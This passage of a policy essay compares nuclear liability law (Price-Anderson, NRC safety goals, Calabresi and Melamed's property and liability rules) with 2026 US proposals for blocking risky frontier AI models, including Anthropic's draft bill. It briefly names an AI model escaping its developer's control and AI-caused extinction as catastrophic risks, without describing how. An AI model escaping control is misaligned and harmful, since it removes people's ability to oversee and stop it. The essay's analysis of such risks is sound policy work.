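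In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a "prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk." He therefore objects to the exposure itself, whether or not an accident follows. A prima facie right holds unless something outweighs it. This right cannot be absolute, because even driving to work puts other people in some danger, and a society that forbade every such danger would forbid almost everything. Hansson holds that the right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

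Driving mostly passes this test, because people who endanger others on the road also benefit from being able to drive. A reactor is a harder case, because someone living a mile away may pay the same price for electricity as someone two hundred miles away while bearing far more of the danger. Jobs and local taxes from the plant may make up the difference, but a large benefit to the country as a whole would not be enough, because each exposed person has to gain.

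Economists' estimates of the cap's value measure expected losses, so they cannot settle whether a liability law can accept a risk on the public's behalf. Hansson (2004) distinguishes five common meanings of "risk" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, and expected value is one of them. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people equals one certain death, regardless of who the people are and whether they agreed to the risk.

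The democratic argument also does not apply to people across a border, who cannot vote on the cap. The problem is much larger with AI, because a model released in the United States could help to harm people anywhere, and about 96 percent of the world's people live outside the country.

Future people have no vote either. Nobody can ask for their consent, and legislatures constantly make decisions that affect them, so their lack of a vote cannot be a reason to forbid every lasting risk. They may also inherit the benefits. But majority rule is fair partly because the losers can try to win the next election, and that does not help someone who inherits contaminated land.

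### Consent, full payment and partial payment

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew a now-standard distinction between two ways the law protects what a person owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you own must first get you to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without your agreement as long as they pay "an objectively determined value," which a court usually sets.

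A builder who wants your house needs your agreement to buy it, but a driver who wrecks your car only has to pay for the damage. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) notes that a liability rule lets people who value something more than its holder does "compel transfers to themselves and pay damages." The usual justification is that bargaining in advance would cost too much, since a driver cannot negotiate with everyone who might be on the road that day.

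Calabresi and Melamed also used the distinction to explain criminal penalties. The threat of prison protects a car owner's right to refuse to sell. If a thief who was caught only had to pay what the car was worth, the owner would in effect lose that right.

Accident law consists mostly of liability rules, so a company can normally run a reactor without its neighbors' consent. The law allows this partly because the company must pay them if an accident harms them. A cap on liability removes part of that payment and still does not require their consent.

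| Rule | Whose agreement the company needs first | What companies owe for $100 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Everyone exposed | Whatever they agreed |
| Liability rule without a cap | Nobody exposed | $100 billion |
| Price-Anderson, accident at one reactor | Nobody exposed | About $16.3 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444, if the developer qualified for the shield | Nobody exposed | $0 |

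Under Price-Anderson, a family that lost a $400,000 house in this accident could claim about $65,000 if a court divided the fund in proportion to losses. Without a cap, the family might collect even less from a bankrupt company, but the company would still legally owe them the full $400,000, as TEPCO owed its victims the full amount of their losses.

Eminent domain also lets the government override an owner's refusal, but the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. The public's need for a road justifies taking a house, but not paying the owner 16 cents on the dollar. Price-Anderson commits Congress only to consider a plan for damage above the cap. A cap with a guaranteed government backstop would come much closer to the constitutional standard, because taxpayers would owe whatever the companies did not.

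Even full payment for injuries may not cover all the harm a risk causes. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may live in fear of an injury even if they know they will be compensated for it. Those who are never injured get nothing for the fear. This is a reason to require consent or a public decision before some risks begin, however generous the compensation would be.

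### Whether the license accepts the risk

Defenders of the cap can answer that Congress made its decision about the danger in the law that requires reactors to have a license, and that the cap only settles who pays after an accident. *Vermont Yankee* supports them, because it says that Congress chose to try nuclear energy.

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Congress did not define the phrase or attach a number to it. The commission decides what it means through regulations and judgments about particular plants, and courts have accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The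 commission may weigh costs against benefits when it considers requiring more safety than that.

Licensing a reactor comes much closer to the ordinary meaning of accepting a risk than the liability cap does. Officials examine a particular reactor, consider what could still go wrong, and decide whether it may run. The company has to make the case for its reactor, and people living nearby can ask for a hearing.

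In August 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, the commission went further and said how much risk it was aiming for. Its safety goals compare the danger from a reactor with the dangers people already face:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the limit was 5 in 10 million.
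- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit was 2 in a million.

If 100,000 people lived within ten miles, a plant could meet the cancer goal and still be expected to cause one cancer death every five years. The goals guide the commission's rules, and a plant does not automatically lose its license for missing one. Still, they state an acceptable level of risk as a number the public can dispute, which Congress never did in the Price-Anderson Act.

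The comparison with everyday dangers has a serious gap because it ignores how many people an accident could kill. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that gives everyone within ten miles a fatal cancer. Each person's risk is half the limit, so the plant meets the goal whether 5,000 people live there or 500,000. The calculation also leaves out lost homes and land. Radiation killed nobody quickly at Fukushima, so an identical accident would add nothing to the risk measured under the first goal, although TEPCO expects to pay about $86 billion in compensation.

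The license is good evidence that the government accepted a small risk of death for the people living near a reactor, but much weaker evidence that anyone accepted, on their behalf, the chance of losing their homes for a fraction of what they were worth. Their compensation for that loss would depend on the liability law.

### When the government could block an AI model

No federal statute requires a license to release a frontier AI model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). By October, the administration also had a framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published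 the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Officials may have been deciding which risks to accept by a standard the public could not check.

Several proposals in Congress would have put such a power into law. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported these terms from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The negotiators had not agreed on how strong the government's power would be. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same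 risks.

Under the senators' proposal, the commerce secretary could have asked an AI developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable," according to its story republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). How much residual risk the law allowed would have depended on that definition. In nuclear law, Congress also left "adequate" undefined, but it created a specialist commission to work out the meaning, and no reactor could run until the commission was satisfied.

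The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that committee action would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules anyway, because he thought existing powers were enough.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

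*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to make its case for an order to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

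Suppose government experts think a model has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-100 chance per year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is between 10 and 10,000 a year, and nobody can narrow the range. A reactor with risks that uncertain would not get a license, because its owner could not show that the public was adequately protected. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the danger was imminent. With so much uncertainty, it would probably fail, and the model would stay on the market.

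There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government that can block a product on its own can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that the executive branch had already targeted. But judges could guard against this without requiring proof of imminent disaster. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) had itself suggested looser options. An agency could act if an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" that remained despite the developer's safeguards, or if the developer had not had a proper evaluation. Imminence mattered only for emergency measures before a court had ruled.

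The framework would also have developers estimate the risk that remains after their precautions and publish the estimate every six months. An independent evaluator would say publicly whether it agreed. Lawmakers would then have current risk estimates, whereas Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in 1965 without the latest damage estimates.

Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would set standards for the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include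 everything the company wanted in law. Cimino also promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

The draft's thresholds raised the question of whether it accepted smaller disasters. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage "isn't really a problem." The consultant Mark Neely disagreed, arguing in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that a threshold for blocking a model does not declare smaller harms acceptable.

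Neely is right that a company could still owe damages for a smaller disaster. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from liability. But the draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. Below the threshold, no federal official could have stopped the model in advance, and victims would have had to sue afterward. Calabresi and Melamed would call this a liability rule, under which the developer may impose the risk if it pays for the harm. Whether this is tolerable depends on whether the developer can pay, and the draft's thresholds do not depend on the developer's assets.

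A bill introduced in July would give the government a more direct power by letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It is much easier to show that a system could cause such harm than that it is about to, but a test based on capability could also cover useful systems that are unlikely ever to hurt anyone.

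### Harms that leave nobody to compensate

Liability law can compensate for a death only if someone is alive to receive the money. When one person dies in an accident, their family can sue. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no family to sue, no court to hear the case and no company to pay. Nobody would be compensated, whether liability was capped at zero, capped at $16 billion or unlimited.

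The same is partly true of disasters short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of people with valid claims, but it might also bankrupt the insurers and the governments that had promised to back them.

Liability can still affect what a developer does before a catastrophe. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would pay punitive damages after a near miss. Under Trout's, it would pay a fee before training. Either might prevent a catastrophe, but neither would compensate the victims if one happened. If the developer pays and goes ahead, the people exposed to the risk have to rely entirely on whoever allowed the system to run.

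The arguments for letting a legislature accept a risk are also weakest here. Renewing the law cannot count as approval of a risk like this, because voters would not be alive to reverse the decision if the catastrophe happened. Hansson's condition would require the system to work to the advantage of each person exposed, including people in countries that may get little benefit from AI.

TechSpot notes that Anthropic warned of such dangers in its preliminary prospectus. An investor who read the warning could decline to buy the shares, but everyone else faced the same danger without a comparable way to refuse it.

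The NRC's safety goals suggest what a stricter public standard might look like. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a given year would give each person the same chance of dying, which is twice the NRC's limit for a quick death from a nearby reactor accident. A system that just met the limit would have a 1-in-2-million chance of causing extinction each year, or 4,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people. Even that may be too permissive, because applying the goal this way counts extinction as 8 billion separate deaths and gives no extra weight to the loss of all future generations.

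A legislature could also decide that nobody may impose such a risk at any price. Calabresi and Melamed called a right inalienable when the law forbids its sale even between a willing buyer and seller. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a similar ban on superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who ignore the rules. Deciding which systems to ban is difficult because nobody can show that the chance of disaster from a very capable model is exactly zero.

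Without a ban, someone has to decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Anthropic's draft specifies how large a harm must be before the government can act, but its only standard for probability is the word "imminent," so a judge would have to decide what chance of extinction is high enough to stop a model.
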